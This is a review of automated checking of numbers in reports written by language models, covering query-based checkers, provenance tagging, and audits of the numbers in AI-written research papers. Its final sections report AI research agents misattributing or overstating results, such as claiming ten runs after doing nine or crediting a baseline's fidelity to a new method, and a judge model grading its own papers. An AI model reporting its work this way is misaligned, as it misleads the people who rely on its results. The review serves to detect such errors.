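The formulas also assume that CEDAR detects failures. If a wrong query returns a plausible number, the filter accepts it and the better methods later in the schedule never run. This may partly explain why CEDAR's verdicts were right for only about 91% of the claims in the AggChecker set when the accuracy target was 99%.

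### What an editor would get

CEDAR did much better than AggChecker on the same 392 claims. Precision and recall here refer to detecting errors, and the counts are the ones that fit the published percentages.

| | AggChecker | CEDAR |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 36.2% | 59.7% |
| Recall | 70.8% | 89.6% |
| Claims flagged | 94 | 72 |
| Real errors among them | 34 | 43 |
| Errors missed | 14 | 5 |

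An editor who checked only the claims CEDAR flagged would look at 72 claims instead of 392 and find 43 of the 48 errors. About four in ten flags would be false alarms. The model calls cost $18.12, less than 5 cents per claim, so the editor's time would cost far more.

Precision depends heavily on how many errors a text contains. On 100 claims about Wikipedia tables from the TabFact dataset, CEDAR's precision was 87.9%, although its recall was slightly lower, at 85.3%. About a third of those claims were false, compared with 12% of the claims in the articles. CEDAR wrongly flagged similar shares of the true claims, about 6% in TabFact and 8% in the articles, but the articles had far more true claims to flag by mistake. On a well-edited report with very few errors, most flags would be false alarms even if the checker worked just as well.

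CEDAR can also check words, such as the name of a record holder, by measuring how similar the query's result is to the claimed text. It caught all the errors in a set of 50 such claims, but two-thirds of its flags were false alarms.

If no method produces a query that runs, CEDAR marks the claim as correct. This fail-open choice reduces the number of flags, but an editor who sees only the marks cannot tell a recomputed figure from one that CEDAR failed to test. A fail-closed checker would treat such claims as unverified. That is safer for a report written by a language model, because a figure with no basis in the data may be one for which no query works.

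### Larger databases and newer models

The models in CEDAR's tests are several generations old, and most of its test databases had only one table. *ClaimDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder test, with 80 databases that average 11.6 tables and 4.6 million records. That is too much data for a model to read at once, so it has to write queries.

Theologitis and colleagues started from questions and queries that human experts had vetted. They ran the queries, gave the answers to GPT-5, and asked it to write claims that the answers supported or contradicted. GPT-5 also wrote claims that the data could not settle, such as a statement about how many families in a town choose homeschooling when the database covers only school enrolment. The three labels, "entailed", "contradicted" and "not enough info", correspond to confirmed, contradicted and undecided. A panel of three other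 models removed faulty claims.

The researchers then tested 30 models on about 1,000 claims, with equal numbers for each label. Each model received the full claim, including its value, and could run up to 20 queries. GPT-5 mini was the most accurate at 82.7%, followed by Claude Haiku 4.5 at 80.9% and Gemini 3 Flash at 80.1%. Seventeen models scored below 55%. Without access to the database, GPT-5 mini scored 36.7%, close to chance.

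These were small, cheap models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, so 83% should not be taken as a limit for the leading models of late 2026. The pattern of mistakes is more informative. GPT-5 mini's scores for each verdict were:

| Verdict | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 87.5% | 75.4% |
| Contradicted | 71.3% | 95.2% |
| Undecided | 96.3% | 77.7% |

Like CEDAR, GPT-5 mini caught most of the false claims but raised many false alarms. Nearly three in ten of the claims it labeled contradicted were either true or impossible to settle from the data. It also gave a definite verdict on 22% of the claims that it should have left undecided. Several open models instead left too many claims undecided when the data could settle them. Qwen3 did this for about half of such claims.

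Few of these mistakes came from broken code. GPT-5 mini's queries ran and returned a result 93% of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5's did so 99% of the time. The queries that failed were spread evenly between right and wrong verdicts. The models wrote valid SQL that often computed the wrong thing, which a database doesn't flag as an error.

*Thucy* (2025) divides the work among several agents. One finds relevant data sources, one studies how the tables are arranged, one writes the queries, and a fourth directs the others and decides when it has enough evidence. The system returns its queries and their results along with the answer, so a person can see what it calculated.

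*Evergreen* (2026) deals with claims about written records, such as the claim that at four airlines more than 15% of customer complaints concern flight delays. A database can count these complaints only after something has read each conversation and labeled its subject. *Evergreen* turns the claim into a query that includes these reading steps. A model carries them out, so the count is only as reliable as the model's labels.

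### When a wrong query confirms a wrong claim

A wrong query can return the claimed value by coincidence. If the claim is also wrong, the checker confirms it, which is a false accept. Using the claimed value to help choose the query makes false accepts more likely, because the search then favours queries that return that value.

The AggChecker trial can be used to test this effect because Jo and colleagues ran the system on keywords alone, then added the other two factors one at a time. The counts below are again calculated from the published percentages.

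| | Keywords only | With the claimed value | With document priors as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right query ranked first | 10.7% | 53.1% | 58.4% |
| Claims flagged | 338 | 104 | 94 |
| False alarms | 293 | 70 | 60 |
| Errors caught, out of 48 | 45 | 34 | 34 |
| Errors confirmed | 3 | 14 | 14 |

Adding the claimed value made the right query five times as likely to come first and removed 223 false alarms, but it also raised the number of false accepts from 3 to 14. In all 14 cases, AggChecker had matched a wrong claim to a wrong query whose result agreed with the claim.

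The comparison somewhat overstates the harm. Using keywords alone, AggChecker usually picked a wrong query whose result did not match the text, and it flagged 86% of all claims. Flagging 86% of the claims at random would be expected to catch about 41 of the 48 errors, so catching 45 is little evidence of skill. Few editors would want that version. Still, reducing the number of flags does mean missing more errors, and an editor would not know that some of the unflagged claims were wrong.

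The outdated football claim shows this bias. The right query for "three were for repeated substance abuse" returns 4 on the updated data. Because 4 does not match the claimed 3, AggChecker lowers that query's likelihood, and any candidate that does return 3 gets 999 times as much weight as the right query. Small whole numbers are especially risky because many queries return them. If each of 100 wrong candidates independently has a 1% chance of returning the claimed value, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

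CEDAR hides the value from the model, but its plausibility filter compares each result with that value, and the agent's tool gives hints based on it. CEDAR also uses the first query that passes the filter as an example for other claims in the same document, so one wrong translation can influence the rest. CEDAR missed 5 errors, while AggChecker missed 14, which suggests that better translation can reduce false accepts even when the value is still used as a clue.

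The filter could lead CEDAR to confirm a false claim, such as "the margin rose 2%". The right query divides the change by the starting margin and returns 19.8. If the filter compares powers of ten, it rejects this query, because 2 is in the ones and 19.8 is in the tens. CEDAR then tries another query. If that query subtracts one margin from the other, it returns 1.98, which passes the filter and rounds to 2, so CEDAR wrongly confirms the claim.

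Errors of this size may be more common in text from language models than in the newspaper articles used to test CEDAR. Of 200 reports sampled for *MM-ReportBench*, 38.5% contained invented numbers, which were often ten times too large or too small, or came from the wrong column. CEDAR would still mark such a claim as wrong if none of its queries returned a matching value. But it would first try every method in the schedule, at the highest cost, and each extra attempt gives a wrong query another chance to match.

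One remedy is to choose a query before looking at the claimed value, then compare its result with that value only once. A mismatch would go to a person instead of starting another search. This removes the bias, but the claimed value can no longer help find the right query. Jayasekara and Trummer tested two standard prompts for turning questions into SQL, using GPT-3.5 without the claimed value as guidance. The prompts caught 64% and 70% of the errors, fewer than CEDAR did, and only 15% of their flags were real errors. Newer models translate better and so need the claimed value less, which probably makes this approach more practical now.

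A checker can also test more than one reading of a sentence. "The margin rose 2%" could mean a relative increase of 2% or an increase of two percentage points. The checker could calculate both and, if the verdicts differ, leave the claim undecided and report both results. An editor could then quickly correct the wording.

### Comparing and reusing translations

Agreement between separate translations is another sign that a query may be right. *MM-ReportBench* turns each numerical claim into a question with the claimed value as the expected answer, then applies a two-of-three vote. A claim that does not pass the vote stays unverified.

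If each of three models translates a claim correctly 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, at least two of them will be right 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of the time. Shared misreadings would lower that figure.

Six business analysts also scored 100 of the reports by hand. Their scores averaged about 3.5 points higher than the automated ones, probably because the queries caught wrong numbers that the analysts overlooked. The automated and human scores correlated closely, but the scores were for whole reports, so the correlation does not establish how often the vote was right about a single claim.

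Voting compares results on one set of data, where two different queries can agree by accident. If every player suspended for gambling had received a lifetime ban, counting all gambling suspensions and counting lifetime bans for gambling would give the same number. *SeQLean* (Gadgil, Gupta and Nair, 2026) uses a stricter test. The system generates two translations of the same question, ideally one written for speed and one for readability. It then tries to prove in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, that the two would return the same answer on every possible database.

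Such a proof would show that the two gambling queries differ. But it cannot show that either query matches what the writer meant, and Gadgil and colleagues present it only as a consistency test that wrong translations are unlikely to pass. Two queries that both subtract the margins would pass, even if the writer meant something else.

Translating sentences into queries is easier to control when the same claims recur, as in a monthly sales report, because a person can review each query once and reuse it. Scrutinizer, an earlier system, similarly learns translations from the fact-checkers who use it.

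*AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) automates part of this work. The system starts with model outputs that people or test programs have labelled right or wrong. A language model writes several small sets of checks as Python code, then proposes changes based on examples that the checks wrongly accepted or rejected. After 20 rounds, the system keeps the set that best predicts the labels. In the paper's tests, that set contained between one and six checks.

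The tests covered mathematics, programming, instruction following and calls to software tools, but not written reports. On the tool-calling task, GPT-5.4's first set of checks scored 30.1 on F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100. After the search, the score was 85.1. Both figures appear to come from the same labelled outputs that guided the search, so they probably overstate how well the checks work. When Pezeshkpour and Hruschka applied the finished checks to another model's outputs, GPT-5.4's set scored 49.7, no better than its first set, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 23.7 to 74.3.

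Reusable checks therefore need retesting whenever a different model starts writing the reports. If the reviewer missed a mistake in a check, the check also repeats it every month.

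## Can a number be tied to its source while the report is being written?

A checker that starts from a finished report has to work out where each number came from. The model was given the sales figures before it wrote "sales rose 8.6%", but the sentence doesn't link to them. Much of the checker's work is therefore extracting claims and finding the right query. A system can avoid much of this work by recording each number's provenance (the data, run or document it came from) as the model writes.

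A model can tie a number to its source in two main ways as it writes the report. It can put the number inside a tag that names a stored value, so that ordinary software can compare the two, or it can write only the value's name and have the software fill in the digits.

### Tagging a number

Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, presented a tagging system from the World Bank, which publishes economic statistics that people can now ask chatbots about. Suppose a user asks how fast the Philippine economy grew in 2024. The chatbot queries a database, which returns a record with seven fields:

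| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifier | clm_7ef6 |
| Indicator | GDP growth |
| Entity | Philippines |
| Time | 2024 |
| Value | 5.7 |
| Unit | Percent |
| Metadata | Details such as the dataset's version |

Solatorio calls this record a "claim", but it is part of the source data rather than the report. The chatbot's instructions require the model to put every number from the database inside a tag with the record's identifier, as in `<claim id="clm_7ef6">5.7</claim>`. A program called the verifier then looks up the identifier and compares the number in the tag with the stored value.

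The verifier is part of the software that displays the answer. This matters because a model can print a tick or the word "verified" beside any number. The software ignores such marks and adds its own badge only after the verifier has checked the number.

Every number ends up verified, bare or flagged. A verified number has a tag and matches its record, so it counts as confirmed. A bare number has no tag and appears as ordinary text, so it counts as undecided. A flagged number has a tag but fails the check, and the software puts a warning beside it. It usually contradicts its record, though the sample code also puts a warning on a tag with an unknown identifier.

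PCN is therefore fail-closed, unlike CEDAR, because a number gets no badge unless it passes.

### The four match rules

Each application has a policy, a set of permitted match rules, and a number passes if it satisfies at least one of them. In the formulas below, *v* is the number in the tag, converted to the record's unit, and *r* is the stored value.

| Rule | Condition | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
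| Exact | *v* = *r* | Drug doses |
| Rounded | round(*v*, *d*) = round(*r*, *d*), where *d* is the number of decimals | Economic growth |
| Alias | *v* × *s* = *r* for a permitted scale *s*, such as 1,000 for "K" or "thousand" | Amounts in thousands |
| Tolerance with a qualifier | *r* − *a* ≤ *v* ≤ *r* + *a*, where *a* is the larger of δ and ρ × abs(*r*), and the text has a permitted qualifier such as "about" | Journalism |

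The tolerance rule lets developers set how far a figure described as "about" can be from the computed value, using a fixed allowance δ and a proportional allowance ρ. If δ is 0 and ρ is 0.1, the allowance on 5.7 is 0.57, so "about 6%" passes but a plain "6%" does not.

The Philippine figure shows how much depends on the policy. These are the results if the policy permits only rounding to one decimal, or only rounding to a whole number:

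| What the model writes | One decimal | Whole number |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7 with a tag | Verified | Verified |
| 6 with a tag | Flagged | Verified |
| 6.4 with a tag | Flagged | Verified |
| 5.7 without a tag | Bare | Bare |

The whole-number policy verifies 6.4 because the formula rounds both 6.4 and 5.7 to 6. Readers would take "6.4%" as accurate to one decimal, so this is a false accept. The half-unit rule would have rejected 6.4.

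The alias rule is too strict for ordinary prose. One of Solatorio's examples gives Philippine GDP in 2020 as $361,751,145,451.597. Writing this as "$362 billion" fails the rule because 362 times a billion does not exactly equal the stored value, so a developer would also have to permit rounding to the nearest billion.

A demonstration in the paper has a similar problem. The database returned Philippine growth as 5.69201612823412, the model wrote 5.69%, and the exact rule flagged it. Few readers would call 5.69% an error, and rounding both figures to one decimal would have verified it.

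### What the theorems guarantee

Solatorio proves several properties of PCN. Soundness means that every verified number matches a stored record under the policy. Completeness means that every number with a valid tag that matches its record gets a badge. Under the fail-closed theorem, a number stays unverified if it has no tag, if its tag names no record, or if it fails the match. Solatorio also proves that nothing the model writes can create a badge. If the data provider also signs its records cryptographically, nobody can alter one without the verifier noticing, unless they break the signature scheme.

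Most of the proofs are only a line or two long because the properties follow from the design. For example, the verifier issues a badge only when it finds a match, so every badge corresponds to a match.

Another result is that a looser policy never removes a badge that a stricter one awarded. This is true if the looser policy keeps all the old rules and adds new ones. It can fail if a developer replaces one-decimal rounding with whole-number rounding. For example, a stored value of 5.54 and a printed value of 5.46 both round to 5.5 at one decimal, but to whole numbers they round to 6 and 5.

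The theorems guarantee only that a number matches a stored record, not that the record is true or answers the user's question. Solatorio describes these guarantees as intentionally modest. If the model tags the 2023 record in a sentence about 2024, the number will pass even though it is for the wrong year.

The check also does not cover the words around the number. In the demonstration, the model wrote that growth in 2024 "is projected to be" 5.69%. The record did not describe the figure as a projection, and PCN cannot check whether "projected" is correct.

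### How often do models add the tags?

PCN works only if the model tags its numbers. Solatorio says only that early experiments with prompting or light extra training achieved "reasonable recall", and reports no large trial.

The World Bank has since put the system into use. The bank's code repository, *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, offers free JavaScript and Python packages and an example chat application. Developers can set a policy for each record, according to the bank's project page. The documentation for the World Bank's *Data AI Chatbot* lists PCN as an optional feature. It also covers Data360 Chat, a version of the chatbot set up for the bank's development indicators. It gives no figures for how often models tag their numbers or how often the tagged numbers pass.

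The World Bank blog post *Strengthening governance and trust in AI-based data dissemination with Proof-Carrying Numbers* acknowledges that models may ignore instructions, including the instruction to use PCN's format. If a model tagged 90% of its numbers, an answer with 20 numbers would have two without a badge on average, even if all 20 were right. Readers who often see correct numbers without badges may stop treating a missing badge as a warning. Developers could search the finished answer for untagged numbers and label each one "unverified".

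*ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to giving a measured rate. It describes a system the team built at Google that does computer science research and writes papers about it. While drafting, the model tags each sentence that contains a number, and the tag names a line in the experiment's log. Software checks the tags, and a model rewrites what fails.

In 15 papers, 627 of 639 numerical claims (98.1%) matched a log entry. This suggests that a recent model can tag nearly all its numbers when software keeps checking them. Most of the 12 failures were mistakes by the checker, such as reading the "80" in "80GB GPU" as a result. However, the match rule was loose. It allowed a 5% difference, so any number from about 5.4 to 6.0 would match a logged value of 5.7. The system also removes the tags from the final paper, so readers cannot follow them.

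### Writing names instead of numbers

*Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduced SymGen, a method in which the model can leave the figures out of its text. The model receives the data as a list of named fields. To mention a basketball player's points, it writes the field's name in double curly brackets, and a small program replaces the name with the value. The brackets can also hold a calculation, such as adding the points from the first two quarters to get the half-time score. In the finished text, a reader can hover over a figure to see which field it came from.

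A model that writes a reference to a field instead of a number can't miscopy the number, but it can still name the wrong field. Three of the researchers checked the references in SymGen's summaries of 20 basketball games and judged 99.8% correct with GPT-3.5 and 99.5% with GPT-4.

For comparison, a simple program searched the finished text for each value in the data and linked it to the matching field. It was right only 35% and 46% of the time. The data for each game had 644 fields on average, so a "12" might be one player's points or another's rebounds. This result strongly supports recording the link during writing, though the program ignored the surrounding words, which a better checker would use.

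Writing names in place of numbers made some tasks harder for these models. In the main writing tests, up to 4% of the texts contained a reference that the program could not fill in. On 32 questions about company finances, without worked examples, GPT-3.5 gave 30 acceptable answers in ordinary text but 21 with SymGen. GPT-4's count fell from 30 to 28. In one case, the model named the right values to compare but picked the wrong one as the highest, probably because the digits were not in the text it had written. Current models are much stronger, so the drop would probably be smaller.

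The researchers also tested whether the links help people find errors. They took five summaries they had checked and made faulty versions by replacing one reference with another whose value differed by no more than 2. Sixty people recruited online each judged four summaries, two with links and two without, and earned a bonus for correct answers.

| | With links | Without links |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per summary | 1.98 minutes | 2.50 minutes |
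| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Ease, from 1 to 5 | 4.14 | 3.63 |

People were about 20% faster and felt slightly more confident with the links, but they were no better at finding errors, even though the links should have exposed them. In one practice example, the text credited Stephen Curry with 38 points when he had scored 37. Hovering over the 38 showed that it was his team's three-point shooting percentage.

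### Figures that nobody has stored

Many figures in a report are calculated from stored values. For example, the company's accounts contain its sales for two years but not the 8.6% growth rate between them. PCN leaves such derived values to future work.

*Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers* (Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues, 2024) describes data-to-paper, a system that guides language models from a dataset to a complete research paper. Before the model writes the results section, the software labels every number in the tables and other results. The model has to attach the right label to each number it uses.

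For a derived figure, the model writes a formula using labelled numbers and adds a short explanation, and the software does the arithmetic. In the sales example, the formula would be (447.9 − 412.6) ÷ 412.6 × 100, with a link on each sales figure. An appendix lists the formulas so that readers can check them, and links to the table, the output file and the lines of code that produced the numbers.

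Data-to-paper is stricter than PCN about missing tags. If any number in the results section lacks a link or has the wrong label, the software sends the section back to the model. The model has instructions to write a placeholder for any value it lacks instead of inventing a number. If a placeholder appears, the software abandons the whole run.

Ifargan and colleagues checked the papers by hand. Of ten papers on questions that the system chose itself, eight had a correct analysis and two had fundamental mistakes. The researchers also gave the system the goals of two published studies and ran it ten times on each:

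- One study asked whether a change in guidelines had affected the treatment of newborns and its results. All ten analyses were correct, but two papers misinterpreted them.
- The other compared several ways to predict how deep to place a child's breathing tube. About 90% of the runs went wrong. The error rate fell to between 10% and 20% when the researchers asked for fewer prediction models.

Most of these papers predate the linking feature, so the audit does not test it. But the serious errors were in the analysis and its interpretation, and a link to faulty code would not have corrected them. With two or three one-sentence comments from a person per run, the system did produce accurate papers, even on the harder task, though the researchers tried this only three times.

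Other systems take their numbers from code without tagging each one, an approach called execution grounding. *Do the Numbers Match the Plot?* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes EDAgent, which explores a dataset and writes a report. One model writes analysis code, the software runs it, and another model summarises the printed results. EDAgent instructs the second model not to add numbers that are missing from the output, whereas data-to-paper enforces its rule with code.

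EDAgent also uses charts to decide how to word a finding. In a dataset of cars, the code computed a correlation of −0.34 between horsepower and sales, which suggests that more powerful cars sell less. A scatter plot then showed one car far from the rest, a Dodge Viper with about 450 horsepower and low sales. The report kept the number but added that this one car might account for much of the pattern.

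GPT-5.1 gave 87.4% of EDAgent's 87 reports the top score for factual accuracy. This is weak evidence, because GPT-5.1 also wrote parts of the reports and saw only a sample of statistics from the data when judging them. Fu and colleagues call execution grounding "necessary but insufficient" for correctness, since code can run without errors and still use the wrong variable.

### Choosing the findings before writing

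A model that picks from a list of correct numbers can still mislead readers by which ones it picks. In a study of brain scans, people with obesity and people of normal weight differed in 10,041 connections between brain regions. After the analysis adjusted for body mass index, the measure used to form the two groups, only 8 differences remained. A report that gave only the first number would be accurate but would suggest that obesity has an effect separate from body mass.

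This example comes from tests of "claim-locked reporting" in *Provenance Before Prose* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026). Their software builds a ledger of findings before any writing starts. Each entry fixes the numbers, the direction of the effect and how strongly the text may state the finding. The entry for the brain scans contains both 10,041 and 8, so the report can't include one without the other. Software prints the numbers, and the model writes only the sentences that connect them.

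Fan and colleagues compared this method with free writing and with a template, where the model chose the values and software inserted them into fixed sentences. They used brain-scan reports and short summaries of clinical trials for the tests.

| | Free writing | Template | Locked findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap in numbers between repeated brain-scan reports | 32.3% | 61.1% | 98.5% |
| Trial summaries that reversed the direction of an effect | 12.0% | 14.3% | 0% |
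| Harmful invented results in trial summaries | About 5.9% | About 2.5% | None found |
| Median time per brain-scan report | 112 seconds | 124 seconds | 77 seconds |

Some of the advantage is built in, because reports printed from the same ledger will contain the same numbers, and the ledger already held the correct direction for each trial. Members of the research team did the human audit, but they did not know which method had produced each text. The template's result is more informative, because 17 of its 119 summaries that stated a clear direction had it backwards even though software had inserted the numbers.

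The ledger has to be correct, because if the original analysis contains a mistake, every report will repeat it in the same form.

### What the links cost

All these methods need structured data. Before the model starts writing, someone has to store each value with its name, unit and date, or save the code that calculates it. Statistical offices and company accounts already provide much of this, but an interview or a market rumour does not. Fan and colleagues note that even a minimal version of their system needs a list of claim types, a list of the things the report may mention, and a set of rules about risky statements. That setup makes sense for a company's monthly report, but checking a single report by hand may take less work.

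PCN also depends on the organisations that own the data. Solatorio expects some of them to hesitate, because a badge links their name to whatever the chatbot wrote and they may fear liability.

Readers may also take a badge on a number as approval of the whole sentence. "New pricing lifted sales to $447.9 million" could have a badge on the sales figure, although the accounts contain nothing about the effect of pricing. Solatorio warns that users may misread badges in this way, yet the chatbot's documentation introduces them under the heading "See which numbers you can trust". The SymGen study gives some reason for concern, since its participants became more confident without becoming more accurate. A label such as "matches World Bank data" would describe the check better than "verified".

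## Does a matching number show that the claim is right?

Most reports have no tags or links, so a checker has to work out where each number came from. The simplest way is to search the source data for the same value and treat a match as support. But with a lot of data, almost any number will match something. Suppose an experiment produces 5,000 results spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a paper gives an invented figure to three decimal places. Each result has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of rounding to that figure, so the chance of at least one match is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99%.

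A report can also attach a real number to the wrong thing. If a model wrote that the company's costs were $412.6 million in 2025, a search of the accounts would find 412.6, but as the figure for sales. Alfaqeeh and colleagues looked for such misattributions in papers by AI research agents, which are language models that run experiments and write up the results largely on their own.

### The papers and their grades

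The papers come from a public benchmark described in *Into the Unknown*. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) recruited ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories. For 15 of their own papers, the scientists proposed follow-up studies that, as far as they knew, nobody had published. They also set the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. One task is to find out how much hardware noise a quantum computing method can tolerate before its output fails.

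Each agent received the original paper, its code and its data. The agent had to run new experiments, write its own paper, and hand in its code and logs. The instructions required every number in that paper to trace to a log entry. Nine agents attempted all 15 problems with no time limit and produced 135 submissions.

GPT-6 Astra graded every submission four times for integrity, completeness, and whether the work met the scientist's conditions. A submission passed the integrity gate only if it satisfied every integrity criterion, each by a majority of the four gradings. Only 21 submissions passed the integrity gate (11 by GPT-6 Astra, 6 by GPT-5.6 Sol and 4 by Claude Opus 5.5), and none passed all three gates.

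The number of submissions that pass depends on the grading. If meeting 90% of the integrity criteria had been enough, 31 would have passed. The papers that GPT-6 Astra graded included its own. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 submissions, it passed 12 of them, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. Both judges gave the best marks to the papers by OpenAI's models.

A failing grade does not show where a wrong number came from. Lee and colleagues report that 85 submissions had numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence, but an agent might have invented such a number or copied it from the wrong run. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore checked the individual criteria. Those on whether the paper matched the code failed 52% of the time, those on whether numbers traced to the records failed 38%, and those against typing results directly into the code failed only 1%. In one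 typical failure, the paper gave 400 rounds of training but the logs showed 320. In another, the agent reported ten repeat runs after doing nine.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

To see where individual numbers came from, Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions. For each number, an annotator saw the passage and the three closest matches in the agent's result files, and could open other files. The annotators did not see the checker's verdicts.

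| Label | Meaning | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | A result file gives this value for the quantity described | 158 |
| Wrong source | The value occurs only as something else | 47 |
| Not found | No entry in the files supports the value | 6 |
| Not a claim | The number is a setting or an extraction error | 45 |

Excluding settings and extraction errors, there were 211 claims. The annotators found no proper support for 53 of them. For 47 of those 53, the value appeared in the agent's files, but only where it referred to something else.

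In one paper, the agent reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for its new method. Fidelity measures how close a quantum state is to the intended one, and 1 is perfect. The files contained 0.99920, but it was the result of the baseline run. In another, the agent reported an error of 0.045 for its model, but the matching entry was a standard deviation, a measure of how much results vary, from a different run. Other agents reported the result of a single run as an average over several.

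Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that most unsupported numbers in this benchmark are misattributed rather than missing from the files. This does not quite show that the agents rarely invent numbers, because an invented number can appear in the files by chance. For example, one agent gave 1.57 as a multiplier for the extra operations a quantum circuit needed. The number matched a log line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds, which is probably not where the agent got it.

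The researchers also searched the files for values they had deliberately made wrong, and 88% of those matched something. Unsupported claims matched only slightly more often, in 50 of 53 cases (94%). The deliberately wrong values were close to ones in the papers, which may have made matches more likely. Still, the counts alone can't show whether a number was copied or invented. Cases like the fidelity figure, where the files contain the same measure for a neighbouring run, are better evidence of misattribution.

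The six claims labelled "not found" weren't necessarily made up either. An agent may have calculated a value without saving it, or quoted it from earlier research.

Both annotators belonged to the research team. They agreed on 94% of the 48 claims they both labelled. But when the main annotator relabelled 20 earlier claims without seeing the original labels, only 75% of the labels stayed the same. Every change was towards "wrong source", so the sample may contain somewhat more than 47 misattributions. The papers also come from one benchmark in the computational sciences, and the mix of errors could differ in a business report.

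### How the checker links a number to a result

The checker that Alfaqeeh and colleagues built is meant to establish that a number belongs to the result the paper describes. It first lists every number in the agent's result files, along with the words that identify it, such as a field name, column header or log line. It leaves out code, notes and the paper itself, because a number in an agent's own prose isn't evidence that an experiment produced it. An early version included a rendered copy of the paper by mistake, so the checker could have counted a number in the paper as evidence for itself.

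The checker then looks for values that match the printed number under the half-unit rule. It ignores matches in bulk data, such as tables with more than 200 rows, because a figure that summarizes an experiment rarely comes from such data.

Each remaining match gets a context score, which measures how many words it shares with the text around the claim:

score = shared words ÷ (√words in either text × √words around the claim)

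Suppose there are eight words around the claim and four in the entry, and they share three. That makes nine different words, so the score is 3 ÷ (√9 × √8), or 0.35. If they shared only one word, the score would be 1 ÷ (√11 × √8), or 0.11, which is below the minimum of 0.12. Entries with long, general descriptions score lower because they add words that the claim doesn't share.

A high score can still be a coincidence. A file may contain hundreds of similar results with similar names, so a wrong number could find a good match there too. The checker tests for this with decoys, which are false values close to the printed one. It moves the number up and down by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 units in the last decimal place, which gives ten decoys. For 0.8749, they run from 0.8739 to 0.8759. The checker scores each decoy as if it had been in the paper, then calculates:

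*p* = (1 + number of decoys that score at least as high) ÷ 11

The printed number passes only if it does better than all ten decoys, because *p* must be no more than 0.1. If no decoy does as well, *p* is 1 ÷ 11, or 0.09, but if even one does, *p* rises to 2 ÷ 11, or 0.18.

The checker "certifies" a number that passes both tests, which counts as a confirmed verdict. It labels any other number "unattributed" if the value has a match outside the bulk data and "untraced" if it does not. Both labels count as undecided. The checker never marks a number as contradicted.

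These are two of the numbers it checked:

| | 0.8749 | 0.1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning in the paper | An entropy, in bits | A result for a model given raw sensor data |
| Matching entries | 2 | 24 |
| Best match | 0.87487, in a field named `half_chain_entropy_bits` | A setting in a training profile |
| Context score | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| Verdict | Confirmed | Undecided |
| Annotators' label | Traceable | Wrong source |

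The sentence with 0.8749 mentions the "half-chain entropy" and "bits", so it shares several words with the field name, and no decoy scored as high. For 0.1000, a search for the value alone would have found 24 matches that seemed to confirm it, but none was the result in the sentence. The best of them scored only 0.01 below the minimum, so a setting with a slightly more similar name could have reached it, though the checker would have accepted that setting only if it also scored higher than the decoys.

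### How much each step helps

Alfaqeeh and colleagues applied the steps one at a time to the 211 labelled claims. They also measured how often each version accepted a false value. For this they used an extra decoy, seven units above the printed number, that the checker's own test did not use.

| Rule | Claims confirmed | Correct | False accepts | Extra decoys accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The value appears anywhere | 208 | 158 | 50 | 87.4% |
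| The value appears outside bulk data | 206 | 158 | 48 | 71.7% |
| The context score is also high enough | 103 | 95 | 8 | 18.9% |
| The number also beats the decoys | 85 | 78 | 7 | 1.3% |

Searching the files for a matching value anywhere rarely catches misattributions, because the files nearly always contain one. This check accepted 95% of the unsupported claims in the papers used during development and 87% of those in eight papers that the researchers drew for a final test.

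The context score removes most of the false accepts. Adding the decoy test removes only one more and loses 17 correct confirmations, so on this sample, a developer who cared only about misattribution would do better without it. The decoy test helps more with invented numbers, cutting the share of false values the checker accepts from 18.9% to 1.3%.

With both tests, 78 of the 85 confirmed claims were right, or 92% (95% confidence interval: 84% to 97%). The researchers had fixed these rules before labelling any claims. In the final eight papers, 27 of 29 confirmed claims were right. These samples are small.

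The 85 confirmed claims make up 40% of the sample, but this overstates how much of a paper the checker can confirm, because the researchers deliberately sampled many claims that it had confirmed. After they corrected for this, its coverage was 23% in the final eight papers, counting only confirmed claims.

The researchers also tried a score based on similar meaning instead of shared words. They used a small language model to compare the passage with each entry, and tuned the new score to be as precise as the original. On 129 claims that they had not used for tuning, the version with the new score confirmed 21, while the original checker confirmed 57. Similarity in meaning works poorly here because a mean and a standard deviation appear in much the same contexts, and often only the exact word in the field name distinguishes them.

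### A model judge with the same evidence

In the comparison in the first section, Claude Opus 5.5 had the annotators' written guide, the passage and the three closest matches for each claim. It accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported claims, while the checker accepted 7, but it also recognised far more of the traceable claims than the checker did.

The choice between them depends on what happens to the claims they don't confirm. The table covers all 211 claims, with the model's totals calculated from the published percentages.

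| | Checker | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims confirmed | 85 | 169 |
| Unsupported claims among them | 7 (8%) | 19 (11%) |
| Claims left for a person | 126 | 42 |
| Unsupported claims among them | 46 (37%) | 34 (81%) |

A confirmation from the model was almost as reliable as one from the checker. The model let through more errors mainly because it confirmed twice as many claims. Four out of five of the 42 claims on the model's list had a real problem, so an editor with little time would find more errors per hour there. The checker's list would be better for an editor who needed to find as many errors as possible, since it contained 12 more errors, along with 80 sound claims.

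Among the 129 claims not used for tuning, the checker and the model both accepted 52, and 51 of those were right. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest letting the checker confirm what it can and using the model to sort the rest for a person to review.

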